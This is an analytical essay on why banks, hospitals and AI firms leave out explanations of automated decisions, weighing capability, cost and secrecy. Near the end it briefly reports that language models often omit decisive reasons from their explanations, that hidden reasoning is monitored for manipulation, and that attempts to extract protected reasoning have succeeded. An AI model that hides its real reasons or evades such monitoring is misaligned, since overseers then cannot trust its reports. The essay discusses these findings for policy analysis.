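The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a medical AI system that works well may not need explaining. As Hatherley and colleagues recount, London observes that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood, but had evidence that both drugs worked. London wants the same kind of evidence for AI and calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice", because less accurate models can lead to deaths. If a black box missed 5 per cent of 1,000 tumours and a readable model missed 8 per cent, the readable model would leave 30 more patients undiagnosed.

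Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took a similar position in 2021, in an article on the "false hope" of current explanation methods in health care. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend interpretability, cite it for the point that post-hoc explanations only approximate a black box, which leaves doctors unsure how faithful the explanations are. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* also warns against requiring explanations of medical black boxes, since at present these would have to be post-hoc.

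Hatherley and colleagues reply that an accurate diagnosis doesn't make a patient healthier unless someone acts on it. Experts tend to reject an algorithm after seeing it make even minor mistakes, especially if they don't understand how it works. Doctors might therefore do more good with a less accurate system that they understand. That is plausible, but Hatherley and colleagues give no example of it, and experiments have found that explanations improve decisions only a little. *To explain or not to explain?* reports the contrary view that health professionals care more about getting useful information from a trustworthy source than about how the source produced it. London wants trials that measure patients' outcomes, and these would show whether doctors were ignoring a good system.

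Evidence that a system works for one purpose may not transfer to another. In one case, a neural network learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent people with asthma straight to intensive care. The network could have passed a test of predicting deaths and still been dangerous for deciding whom to send home. London proposes using a system only for the exact decision it was tested on. This is sensible, but someone has to notice when a new decision differs from the tested one, and a readable model makes this easier.

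*“Just” accuracy?* argues that procedural fairness demands an explanation when AI helps decide who receives scarce medical resources. Outcome trials can't settle this objection. A patient who loses out can accept that the system is usually right and still want to know whether it was right about them. The loan applicant is in the same position. If the record of a late payment is wrong, the refusal can be a mistake even though the bank's model has been thoroughly validated. The applicant can dispute the refusal on that ground only if the bank reveals that the late payment counted.

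*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* reviewed 34 publications on this debate in medicine, spanning six years, and found neither a consensus nor a trend towards one.

### A credit score

The argument that adequate explanations cannot yet be given is weakest for credit decisions. Selbst and Barocas note that models in such areas usually use features that experts have crafted, such as length of employment, so people can at least understand the inputs. Readable models are nearly as accurate as the black boxes that lenders commonly use, and exact attributions for those black boxes take little computation.

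*The regulation of artificial intelligence for health in Brazil* argues that explaining a system's entire decision process is "neither feasible nor necessary". It lists narrower questions that an explanation could answer, including which factors mattered most and which decided the result. The lender can answer both of these questions about our applicant.

Some explanations would be unsatisfying even if accurate. Kroll imagines a bank's model that learns to judge borrowers by the quality of their clothes, which might well predict income. The bank could report this accurately, but Kroll thinks proper validation should have led it to reject the model, because nice clothes don't make anyone creditworthy.

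### An image diagnosis

The accurate models for medical images are deep networks, which really are complex. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* tested how well seven kinds of heat map locate disease, and all seven did significantly worse than human experts. Grad-CAM was generally the best, but it fell furthest short of the experts on small or complicated shapes. A bad score could mean that the map misrepresented the network or that the network really was relying on another part of the image. The doctor can't tell which, so the map doesn't help much in checking the diagnosis. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* finds similar problems, including unstable explanations and too little clinical testing.

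Technical limits are only part of the reason so few researchers try to explain their models' outputs. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 18.8 per cent of studies used any explanation method, although heat maps are easy to produce. It is unlikely that researchers avoided explanations because they make models perform worse. The average overlap between the predicted and actual tumour outlines was 0.916 in studies with explanations and 0.891 in those without, a difference that could be due to chance. Some researchers may have left heat maps out because they didn't trust them, which would be reasonable.

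Validation is a better substitute for explanation in medical diagnosis than in lending, because a biopsy or a later scan can often show whether the diagnosis was right. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of the arguments, describes a case for being less strict about explainability where there is no good alternative, such as in regions with few specialists. A patient there may be better off with a well-tested black box than with no diagnosis. But the review also reports the argument that the need for explanation rises with the consequences of a decision, so an unexplained scan reading that leads to surgery is harder to accept than one that leads to a second scan.

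### A general chatbot

The capability argument is strongest for general chatbots. Nobody can tell how a large language model reached an answer by inspecting it, and the available tools reveal only fragments of the process. Kroll's alternative is also difficult to apply because a chatbot, which might write a limerick for one user and assess a loan for another, has no single purpose against which to test it. Validation is difficult too, because no set of test questions covers everything people might ask. Sarkar offers the consolation that most uses of such models will be mundane and that people rarely want explanations for those.

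*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) gives some grounds for optimism about language models' explanations of their own answers. An observer sees a model's answer to a question and tries to predict its answer to a slightly different one, with and without the model's explanation. A faithful explanation should improve the predictions, and the models' explanations did. Such partial faithfulness can be useful in practice, but it doesn't guarantee that the explanation includes the decisive reason. Experiments with planted hints show that models often leave such reasons out.

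If a bank used a chatbot to decide on loans, it couldn't give our applicant a reliable account of how the chatbot reached its decision. The capability argument would be correct about the chatbot, but it would not excuse the bank, because the bank could have made the same decision with a three-line rule list.

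## The argument that explanations are left out to save money

A bank that could decide on loans with a three-line rule list, and explain every refusal, may still prefer a system that it can't explain. Another bank may have a system it can explain and still send out refusals without reasons. The cost argument attributes both choices to money:

1. Known methods could give the people affected a usable explanation.
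2. Giving it would cost the organisation something.
3. Most of the benefit would go to other people.
4. The organisation expects no penalty large enough to make up the difference.
5. So it leaves the explanation out.

Nobody has to act in bad faith for this to happen. A manager with a fixed budget may simply never approve the work.

Some simple algebra shows when an organisation would leave out an explanation worth having. Let C be what the explanation costs the bank, B what the bank gains from it, E what everyone else gains, and p·F the chance of a penalty for silence multiplied by its size. Explaining pays for the bank only if

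C < B + p·F

but it is worthwhile overall if

C < B + E

Suppose explaining a refusal costs a bank £3 and saves it £1 in phone calls, and the expected penalty for not explaining is £0.50. Applicants gain £10 on average from an explanation, because a few of them discover expensive mistakes. The bank is £1.50 better off if it doesn't explain, although explaining would leave the bank and its applicants £8 better off together, even without counting the avoided penalty.

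An organisation can itself gain from giving explanations, so the assumption that the benefit goes mostly to others isn't always right. Explanations tend to raise trust, and the Dublin experiment on imagined court cases suggested that they also discourage appeals, which saves the organisation money. But a general description of how the AI worked had almost the same effect as a specific explanation, and an organisation can write a general description once and send it to everybody. If the cost argument is right, we should therefore expect many cheap, reassuring explanations and few of the specific kind that help people find mistakes.

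### What executives told the regulator

The most direct evidence about motives comes from three roundtable discussions held in London in March 2019. The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, and the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, held them to identify the obstacles to explaining AI decisions. The government had asked the two organisations to write guidance on the subject. One discussion was for data scientists and researchers, one for chief data officers and other senior executives, and one for data protection officers, lawyers and consultants.

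According to the ICO's *Project explAIn Interim report*, the executives thought organisations could meet the requirements. They felt that some organisations used technical feasibility as an excuse, and that the real reason was more likely to be cost and resources. The ICO concluded that participants generally did not see feasibility as a problem.

Participants also described how explanations get left out without anyone deciding against them. In some organisations, nobody was responsible for explaining AI decisions, and buying a ready-made system made it even less clear whose job it was. Some participants were unsure whether the law gave them any incentive to explain. Others complained that their companies developed products too quickly for the legal and compliance departments to comment, and that managers declared products ready before anyone had built in a way to explain them. One person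 at the data scientists' discussion pointed out that if more people knew their rights, more would use them, which some organisations might not want because of the extra work.

The executives' remark deserves some weight because, by saying that explanations were feasible, they gave up an excuse that their own companies might have wanted. But they were giving opinions about other organisations, and the ICO neither checked those opinions nor recorded how many people shared them. Of the 57 participants, 43 came from the private sector, and few of those represented small firms, which make up over 99 per cent of British companies and are the least likely to have money or specialists to spare. The discussions also took place years before large language models came into general use, so what the executives said about the systems of 2019 may not apply to chatbots.

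Responses to the draft guidance support the same conclusion. Of the 29 people who answered the question, 26 thought it feasible to produce the policies and procedures the guidance described (ICO, 2020). But explaining a decision is harder than writing a policy, and half of those asked about staff training said the guidance had not made them confident about teaching staff to interpret a system's outputs and apply them to an individual. Some worried about the amount of paperwork, and others said the guidance was too long and technical for small firms and firms that buy their systems from someone else.

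### What two citizens' juries chose

How much an organisation ought to spend on explanations depends partly on how much people want them. To find out, the ICO and health researchers in Manchester commissioned two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence before answering questions. Each jury had 18 members, chosen to match the population of England and to have a typical range of views on AI. The juries met in Coventry and Manchester for five days each in February 2019. The witnesses included one expert who argued for putting accuracy first and another who argued for explanations.

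The jurors had to choose between three imaginary systems. One was 75 per cent accurate and explained its decisions fully, one was 85 per cent accurate and explained them partially, and one was 95 per cent accurate and gave no explanation. They made this choice in four situations:

| Situation | What most jurors preferred |
|---|---|
| Diagnosing a stroke | 95% accurate, no explanation |
| Matching kidneys to transplant patients | 95% accurate, no explanation |
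| Shortlisting job applicants | 75% or 85% accurate, full or partial explanation |
| Choosing offenders for a rehabilitation programme | 75% or 85% accurate, full or partial explanation |

For medical decisions, jurors wanted the right answer quickly and thought patients could do little with an explanation, since they couldn't change the facts behind the decision. For jobs and criminal justice, they wanted people to be able to challenge a decision, do better next time and see that there was no bias. These reasons apply to our loan applicant too, although the juries did not consider loans. No juror thought every AI decision should come with an explanation, and only one wanted explanations where a human wouldn't normally give one.

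Some jurors also said that leaving out explanations would save money by requiring less time and fewer staff. They said this mostly about cases where the public would be paying, though several said it about the private company in the recruitment example.

The jurors faced a harsher choice than most organisations do. A 75 per cent accurate system makes 20 more mistakes in every 100 decisions than a 95 per cent accurate one, but readable models for tabular data usually lose far less accuracy. The ICO acknowledges that some experts consider the trade-off artificial, and says it simplified matters to give the jurors a clear choice. It also accepts that the questions may have encouraged jurors to think of the majority who get a correct decision. Some people at the roundtables doubted that jurors would have given up explanations so readily if they had imagined receiving a wrong diagnosis.

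The juries' answers still matter for the cost argument. If patients gain little from an explanation of a stroke diagnosis, a hospital can sensibly save money by leaving it out. But a company that rejects job applicants without explanation withholds something for which most jurors would have given up at least ten percentage points of accuracy.

### Computing, staff and delay

Providing explanations can require an organisation to use more computing and staff time, accept delays or choose a less profitable model. Between April and November 2025, Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 people who work with AI in finance, at banks, AI suppliers, consultancies and similar firms. They asked the participants to rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed, and to explain their rankings.

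Exact attributions are cheap for a typical lender to compute. They take 0.08 seconds each for a large tree-based model, so a bank that refused 50,000 people a year would need little more than an hour of computing to explain every refusal. Other kinds of explanation take far more computing. One bank's developer told Evite and colleagues that finding a counterfactual means "a very expensive search if it's a big model". A project manager at the same bank said that explanations had not brought major costs, because the bank used AI on a small scale. At a bank that used more AI, the people in charge of costs looked closely at how many requests staff sent to a model.

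Staff time can easily cost more than computing. One interviewee had shown charts of SHAP scores to a business team that was used to older statistical models. The team couldn't understand the charts, so the interviewee had to write plain descriptions by hand of how each feature affected the result. Another used language models for this, but a third warned that someone has to keep checking the models' output. Explanations also prompt questions. If one in ten of the bank's 50,000 refused applicants wrote back and each reply took 20 minutes, the replies would take 1,667 hours a year, roughly one full-time job.

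Whether delay matters depends on who is waiting. One project manager was happy to start a job in the evening and collect the results in the morning. Another said that staff dealing with customers would never use a model that took an hour. An overnight wait is acceptable for a refusal letter but not for a decision to block a card payment. Opaque models can also cause delays. Evite and colleagues cite earlier research in which organisations worried that their supervisors would take longer to approve more complex models.

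A bank that gives up a black box might also lose business. One interviewee's team had built an opaque credit model using unusual data, such as how often people logged in to the bank's app or used cash machines. The bank's credit card business grew by 40 per cent, bringing in about $5 million in transactions. The $5 million doesn't measure what choosing a readable model would have cost the bank, because transactions aren't profit, and a readable model given the same data might have done nearly as well.

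The interviews show where the costs arise, but they are weak evidence that explanations are missing because of cost. Many participants ranked cost below accuracy and compliance, which they regarded as requirements for any system. But one said that projects without a budget "will simply not fly", and a factor that people rank low can still stop a project. Many participants had not seen their company's accounts. The sample was mostly European, and the study was about explanations for finance professionals, so it could not show how much a bank would spend on explaining a refusal to a customer.

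### The price of a one-sentence rule

In *Optimal Comprehensible Targeting*, Zhang (2025) measures how much profit a firm loses by using a rule that anyone can understand. The firm is a shop deciding which customers to send a discount coupon by post. Zhang compares a black box, which can decide separately for each customer, with a one-sentence rule that a sales assistant could say aloud and that is the shop's entire policy rather than a summary of it.

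The data come from a retailer that sold mainly electronics. Before December 2003 it ran an experiment with 176,961 households, each with an even chance of getting a $10 coupon. Because the retailer chose recipients at random, Zhang could estimate what other ways of choosing them would have earned. Zhang assumed a profit of 45 cents on each dollar of sales and postage of 37 cents. A coupon is then worth sending if it raises a customer's expected spending by more than 0.37/0.45, or about 82 cents.

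To build the rule, Zhang turned the customer records into yes-or-no clauses, such as "bought nothing last November", and joined them with "and", "or" or "either but not both". With 50 facts about each customer and three clauses for each fact, there are 243 million possible three-clause rules. To avoid testing them all, Zhang's program found the best single clause, kept it, and then added the best second and third clauses, testing only about 5,400 combinations. The resulting rule sends coupons to people who bought a lot at Christmas over the previous two years but did not spend heavily in spring, and to people who spent little during the previous year's holiday promotion.

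Zhang tested each method on the fifth of the customers not used to build it:

| How the shop chooses | Profit per customer |
|---|---|
| Neural network trained to maximise profit | $3.03 |
| One-sentence rule learned from the data | $2.80 |
| Causal forest (many decision trees combined) | $2.78 |
| Lasso (a weighted sum of selected features) | $2.70 |
| One-sentence rule fitted to a neural network | $2.59 |
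| Coupon for everyone | $2.42 |

The one-sentence rule earned 23 cents less per customer than the best black box, a loss of 7.5 per cent. Zhang calls this difference the cost of explanation. The rule still earned 38 cents more per customer than sending everyone a coupon, so it captured about 62 per cent of what the shop could gain by choosing who gets one.

Even the 23 cents is uncertain, because only 3.6 per cent of customers bought anything that December and the test depended on those roughly 1,300 buyers. Zhang reports that once the sentence has three clauses, the gap between it and the best network is no longer statistically significant. The sentence also did slightly better than the causal forest and the lasso, though those differences could be due to chance.

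The shop's profit depended almost as much on how it found its rule as on having one. When Zhang first trained a network and then looked for the sentence that best matched it, the profit fell to $2.59, because the sentence reproduced the network's mistakes. Part of the fall may instead have come from having to split the training data between the two steps. But if the result holds elsewhere, companies that finish a product before thinking about explanations, a practice people described at the ICO's roundtables, are making those explanations more expensive.

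### Weighing the loss against a fine

Zhang then considers whether a firm would accept this loss to comply with the EU's GDPR. For a firm with 10 million customers, a loss of 23 cents per customer comes to $2.3 million for the month. Zhang assumes a €20 million fine for not complying, a 10 per cent chance of being fined, and an exchange rate of one dollar to the euro. The expected fine is $2 million, so the firm would save $300,000 by breaking the law. Zhang suggests that regulators could close the gap with larger fines or stricter enforcement.

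The comparison is flawed because it sets one month's loss against a fine that might cover years of violations. If the firm ran such a promotion every month, Zhang says, it would lose $27.6 million a year. If the chance of a fine is 10 per cent a year, the firm would be comparing that loss with an expected fine of $2 million, and would have a far stronger incentive to ignore the law. If the chance is 10 per cent a month, the expected fines add up to $24 million a year, which is again close to the loss. The annual loss is also doubtful, because a coupon may be worth less in February than just before Christmas.

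The fine could also be larger or smaller than Zhang assumes. The GDPR's maximum is €20 million or 4 per cent of global revenue, whichever is larger, and Zhang assumes a firm small enough for the €20 million to apply. But a profit of $3.03 per customer at a 45 per cent margin requires sales of at least $6.73 per customer. With 10 million customers, that is $67 million a month, or more than $800 million a year, and 4 per cent of a year's sales is about $32 million. A 10 per cent chance of losing $32 million has an expected cost of $3.2 million, which is more than the $2.3 million that the firm would save in a month. A regulator may impose much less than the maximum, though. Small changes in the assumptions can therefore reverse the result.

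A more basic problem is that Zhang's standard is stricter than the law's. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions apply when no human is involved and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A $10 coupon hardly has such effects. Refusing a loan might, but the law then requires meaningful information about the logic involved, which need not be a one-sentence policy that applies to everyone. Our bank could keep a black box and tell each applicant which facts counted against them. It would lose no accuracy, and its costs would be computing and staff time. Zhang recognises that lawyers disagree about what the law requires, and chose a single sentence as the form most likely to satisfy a regulator.

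The calculation also leaves out what a firm might gain from giving explanations. Zhang mentions customers' goodwill, simpler training for sales staff and easier checks for discrimination, but could not measure their value from the coupon data, nor the cost of revealing a profitable strategy to competitors. So the 7.5 per cent is one estimate of the cost of one demanding kind of explanation, for one shop in 2003. It is useful mainly because it shows that a firm can measure this cost by experiment. A bank that says explanations are too expensive could run a similar experiment and publish the result.

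### Explanations that stay inside the firm

In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020), Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed people about how their organisations used explanation methods. They found that most explanations went to the organisations' own engineers and few to the people affected. Explanations are therefore not simply out of reach, and this pattern is what we should expect if organisations pay for explanations when they benefit from them.

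But Bhatt and colleagues also found that the limits of current methods made it harder to give explanations to outsiders. An engineer can compare three attribution methods and ignore one that disagrees with the others, but a customer gets one letter and can't tell whether it is misleading. So an explanation may be good enough for debugging but not for customers, and a firm that has one isn't necessarily withholding an adequate explanation to save money.

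The finance interviews suggest that firms also give explanations to those with the power to demand them. One participant, who certifies AI systems for a supplier, said that a system without explainability would not get approval in financial services. Another said that explanations were mostly for the regulator. By contrast, an executive in a market where automated decisions are still weakly regulated said that regulators in a more mature market would want to know how the model worked, but "I don't really get the questions." These are individual accounts, but they fit the claim that firms explain less when they face no penalty for not explaining.

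Many firms also lack explanations because they bought the system from someone else. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, published their latest AI survey on 26 October 2026, with answers from 196 firms. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of them were using AI. Outside suppliers provided 39 per cent of the systems and 53 per cent of those that firms considered highly material, up from 35 per cent in 2024. About a third of respondents said limited transparency into external systems was holding back their use of them.

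The survey also found that only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these external systems in depth, and that 81 per cent relied mainly on suppliers' assurances about safety, according to *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The problem had already appeared in the 2024 survey of 118 firms, where nearly half of those using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

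These answers don't establish the capability argument. A bank that doesn't understand its own system can't explain it to an applicant, but a system it bought may still be possible to understand. The bank could have asked for explanations in the contract, paid more for them or chosen another supplier. Only about half of the firms in the full 2026 survey reported periodic reviews of their systems, although 94 per cent had company-wide policies, principles or standards on AI. We would expect this gap if the cost argument were right, because a policy costs much less than regular reviews. The survey can't confirm that cost was the reason, and it relies on the firms' own answers.

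In another survey from 2026, the research company FT Longitude asked 300 banking leaders in 31 countries about the trade directly. Gibson (2026), in *Banks expect to hand decisions to AI*, reports that 63 per cent would be willing to use a black box if it offered better performance, returns or liquidity than an explainable alternative. This suggests that most of them would give up explainability for a large enough gain. However, the question assumed that the black box performed better, and didn't specify by how much. EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) notes that SAS and Microsoft sponsored the research. Executives from both companies used the results to call for stronger AI governance, and such companies may profit if banks worry about AI governance.

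### When a technical limit is a price

The main objection to the cost argument is that it separates too sharply what organisations can't do from what they won't pay for. Many technical limits are a matter of expense. Searching for counterfactuals in a very large model or tracing circuits in a language model, for instance, is possible but takes a lot of computing power or researchers' time. Someone who says "we can't explain this" may mean that no method exists, or that the method costs a thousand times more than the decision is worth.

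The cost of explaining a model also changes as methods improve. Computing exact Shapley values for models with many features was impractical until Lundberg and colleagues found a fast algorithm for decision trees. Such research needs funding, so some explanations may be impossible today partly because nobody funded the work earlier. A company that spends heavily on making its models more capable and little on understanding them can truthfully say that it doesn't know how they work, but it is partly responsible for not knowing.

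The two arguments overlap but are different. Finding out whether our applicant would have got the loan without the late payment takes one more run of the model, which costs almost nothing. No budget is large enough to extract every reason behind a chatbot's answer, because no available method is known to find them all. Between these extremes, it is useful to compare the cost of an adequate explanation with what is at stake. A bank might reasonably refuse to spend £500 explaining why it declined a £200 overdraft, but refusing to spend £5 to explain a declined mortgage would be unreasonable.

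Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues took a similar view in *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017). They looked at the explanations that the law already requires from people, which mostly concern whether and how a particular factor affected a decision. They concluded that AI systems could generally provide such explanations, though sometimes only with a lot of work, and that society should weigh that work against the benefit. They wrote that we usually demand an explanation when a decision affects someone else, when finding an error would be useful, and when there is some reason to suspect one. The lack of an explanation may itself keep our applicant from meeting the last condition, because someone who doesn't know that a late payment counted has no reason to suspect that the record of it is wrong.

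Comparing firms that use simple models with firms that use complex ones could help show whether firms leave out explanations because of the cost or because they can't produce them. If applicants refused by a scorecard get no more explanation than those refused by a neural network, complexity is probably not the reason. A firm's own records could also help, such as a proposal to explain decisions, with an estimate of the cost and a note of why managers turned it down. Such records would be much better evidence than executives' opinions about other companies, but firms have little reason to release them.

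Changes over time would be even more informative. If the penalty for not explaining rises while the technology stays the same, and accurate explanations soon appear, then firms could have given them all along. If firms instead drop their models or send out empty phrases, the result is harder to interpret, because an empty phrase may be the best they can do or just the cheapest way to comply. If penalties stay the same and explanations spread only after a new method appears, the method may have made them possible or just made them cheaper, and we could tell which only by knowing what the old methods cost.

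The most direct test would be to give an independent team a fixed budget and access to a system that its owner says nobody can explain. The team would try to explain a sample of real decisions, and other people would check the explanations by rerunning the cases with the facts changed. If the team succeeded for a few pounds per decision, the owner could no longer blame the technology. If it failed with a generous budget, the claim that this system can't be explained would be much stronger. Success still wouldn't prove that the owner had left out explanations to save money, because a firm may turn down even a free explanation if it doesn't want outsiders to see what it reveals.

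## Secrecy and other commercial reasons for withholding explanations

A firm that turns down a free explanation is probably protecting something. To allow for this, the earlier inequality needs one more term. Let X be what the bank expects to lose because of what an explanation reveals. Explaining then pays for the bank only if

C + X < B + p·F

In the earlier example, the bank didn't explain its refusals because each explanation cost £3 and was worth only £1.50 to it. If new software cut that cost to zero, a bank that only wanted to save money would start explaining. But if each explanation also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a £5,000 loss, the expected loss X would be £5, and the bank still wouldn't explain.

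How much sympathy the bank deserves for that loss depends on who else loses or gains from it. If explanations help fraudsters to borrow, honest customers pay for part of the damage, but if they help a wrongly refused applicant to win compensation, most of the money the bank loses goes to the applicant.

### Trade secrets

A trade secret is information that is valuable because competitors don't have it, and the law protects it only while its owner keeps it secret. The best-known dispute over a secret algorithm began in 2013, when police in La Crosse, Wisconsin, arrested Eric Loomis after a drive-by shooting. Chesterman (2020) recounts in *Through A Glass, Darkly* that Loomis denied taking part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a stolen car. Before sentencing, the court ordered a COMPAS assessment, which gives risk scores from one to ten. The judge said the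 assessment had identified Loomis as a "high risk to the community", cited it along with the crime and Loomis's record when ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison. Loomis and his lawyer could see the scores but not how COMPAS produced them, because its maker, Equivant, treats the algorithm as a trade secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence. It reasoned that he could check the answers and public records that went into his risk scores, and it required warnings to judges about the tool's limits. But a program can combine correct inputs wrongly, and Loomis had no way to argue that a factor should have counted for less.

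The best argument for secrecy is that a risk score takes data and testing to build, and fewer companies would pay for that work if competitors could copy the result. Rudin's criticism of COMPAS suggests that vendors also have a less flattering reason to prefer a secret model, even where a simple published one would predict equally well. The short rule list from Broward County was as accurate as COMPAS, but nobody could sell it because any court could use it free of charge. A vendor could instead publish its formula and charge for training, support and regular testing, though that might earn less.

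A company can also keep its formula secret from competitors without hiding it from the defendant. Chesterman points out that a court can deal with this kind of opacity by ordering disclosure, which would not help with a system that nobody understands. A judge could let the defendant's expert examine the formula under a duty of confidentiality, and the EU's highest court has since favoured a similar compromise for automated decisions.

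### Copying a model from its explanations

Explanations can help a rival reconstruct an unpublished model. In *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020) used counterfactuals to build faithful copies of black boxes with few queries. A rival who sees a plain refusal learns only that the applicant is on the refusal side of the bank's boundary, but a counterfactual gives a point almost exactly on that boundary. If the bank lends according to a weighted sum of 30 features, 30 such points are normally enough to locate the whole boundary. One is enough if it is the closest approved point to the applicant in straight-line distance, because the shortest line to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, and the direction of that line gives the proportions of the weights.

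Our applicant's case is simple enough that one letter can reveal the bank's whole decision rule. Suppose the bank lists every smallest set of changes that would have led to approval: clearing the late payment and raising the income, or clearing the late payment and cutting the debt. If removing a problem never hurts an applicant, a rival can work out from this list how the bank treats all eight kinds of applicant.

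Curved decision boundaries are harder to copy than straight ones. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) addresses one difficulty, that a copy trained on counterfactuals can have its boundary in the wrong place. It also cites researchers who have used counterfactuals to audit models, so the same information can be useful to both rivals and auditors.

Mohammadi, Malik and colleagues (2022), in *Regulating eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) May Harm Consumers*, knew of no research showing that explanations had led to copycat products or lost trade secrets in practice. To copy a bank's model from its explanations, a rival lender would need many genuine refusal letters or many fake applications, and the copy would repeat the bank's mistakes. A rival with its own loan records can learn from who actually repaid. For an ordinary lender, the expected loss from copying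 is therefore probably small.

### Gaming and lawsuits

People who know what a score rewards may try to raise it without improving what it is supposed to measure. One bank in the finance interviews had a credit model that used data such as how often people logged in to its app. If the bank told refused applicants that logging in helped, they would log in more without becoming safer borrowers. The case for withholding explanations is even stronger in fraud detection, where explaining why a bank blocked a card payment could teach thieves which purchases to avoid.

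But this argument justifies withholding only the reasons that people can fake. People can build a record of paying on time only by doing so, so the bank can safely tell our applicant about the late payment. A model that depends on a secret about app log-ins is also fragile, since the secret may get out.

An explanation can also be evidence in court. If a counterfactual explanation shows that an applicant would have got the loan had they been white, the applicant has some evidence for a discrimination claim. Without it, they might need to see the bank's decisions on hundreds of other people. Chesterman warns that opaque decision-making can help hide this kind of discrimination.

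Even a firm that has done nothing wrong may have reason to be careful, because attributions can make a fair model look biased. A lawyer might reasonably advise against putting them in a letter to an applicant. That risk is a good reason to use direct tests, such as rerunning the application with only the sex changed, but it doesn't justify giving no explanation. It is hard to say how often fear of lawsuits is the real motive, because firms have good reason not to write it down.

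### When the supplier holds the evidence

A supplier's secrecy can leave its customers unable to explain their own decisions. Suppose our bank buys its credit model. The bank has to answer the applicant, but the supplier holds the weights, training data and test results, and has no contract with the applicant. The supplier may not want to share them with the bank either, since the bank could pass them to a cheaper supplier or use them to build its own model. The judge who sentenced Loomis was in much the same position, considering a risk score whose supplier kept its method secret.

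A bank in this position can truthfully say that it can't explain its decisions, so answers from firms that use AI will tend to make AI seem less explainable than it is.

The bank can still rerun applications without the supplier's help, but it can't learn from them whether the training data contained errors or how the supplier tested the model on people like this applicant. The bank has to secure access to that information in the contract, before it has to answer any refused applicants.

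### Reasoning that customers pay for but cannot read

Language models are the clearest modern example of secrecy because their chain of thought already exists as text, and showing it to customers would require no new research and hardly any computing. The chain of thought is often incomplete, but it can contain evidence that is missing from the answer.

OpenAI hid this text when it released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives three considerations: user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the model's reasoning. It elaborates only on monitoring. OpenAI hoped to check the text for signs of trouble, such as attempts to manipulate the user. For this to work, the model had to be free to write anything, so OpenAI could not train it to follow company policies in this text. OpenAI therefore did not want users to see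 the text. It showed them a summary written by a model instead, and acknowledged that this had disadvantages.

In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison (2024) took "competitive advantage" to mean preventing other companies from training their models on o1's reasoning. Willison, who develops software with language models, was unhappy about paying for text that OpenAI would not show and considered hiding it a big step backwards.

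Two years later, this is the normal arrangement. OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, Anthropic's *Thinking* and Google's guide to its Gemini 3 and 2.5 models all tell developers that they will pay for the full reasoning but can read only a summary:

| Company | What the customer can read | Reason in the guide |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A summary, on request | None |
| Anthropic | A summary, on request for the newest models | "Preventing misuse" |
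| Google | A summary, on request | None |

Hidden reasoning can make up most of the output a customer pays for. In an example in OpenAI's guide, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens billed were reasoning. That guide covers GPT-5.5, and Google's doesn't cover Gemini 4, but OpenAI has since made the reasoning of its newer models harder to extract. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54.0 per cent of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2 per cent with GPT-6.2 Astra.

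Anthropic once took the opposite approach. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* (2026) records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while Claude 4 models return a summary. A different model writes the summary, so a bank that used Claude to assess our applicant would get that model's summary of Claude's own account of its reasoning. The bank could not check either the summary or the account against the actual reasoning.

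### Distillation

The companies' main worry is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers commonly use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese developers of using it on Claude without permission. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

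Just Security reports that OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a committee of the US House of Representatives in the same month, and that Google described attempts against Gemini. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which describe increasingly sophisticated ways of training Chinese models on the output of American ones. Copying is therefore a much better-documented threat to these companies than to a lender.

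Raw reasoning is especially useful for copying a model. O'Shei reports that when OpenAI trained smaller models on coding and defensive security tasks, those that learned from the exact reasoning did better than those given summaries. Hiding the reasoning can't fully prevent distillation, because a rival can still train on the answers.

Anthropic gives both commercial and safety reasons for resisting distillation. It said in February that competitors can acquire capabilities through distillation in a fraction of the time and at a fraction of the cost of developing them. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* adds that a copied model can gain those capabilities without the safeguards against uses such as cyberattacks and weapons development. Hiding the reasoning serves both purposes, so the practice alone doesn't show which matters more.

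### Weighing safety against competition

The original safety reason, monitoring, is a good argument against training a model's reasoning to look acceptable. Google's accident with a penalty on written reasoning showed how much information such training can destroy, and OpenAI still described the ability to monitor chains of thought as a core goal in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra. But a company can leave the reasoning untrained and still show it with a warning. Showing it might lead to complaints about rude or alarming passages, which could create pressure to train them away, but that is a weaker argument for hiding the reasoning than the one OpenAI gave.

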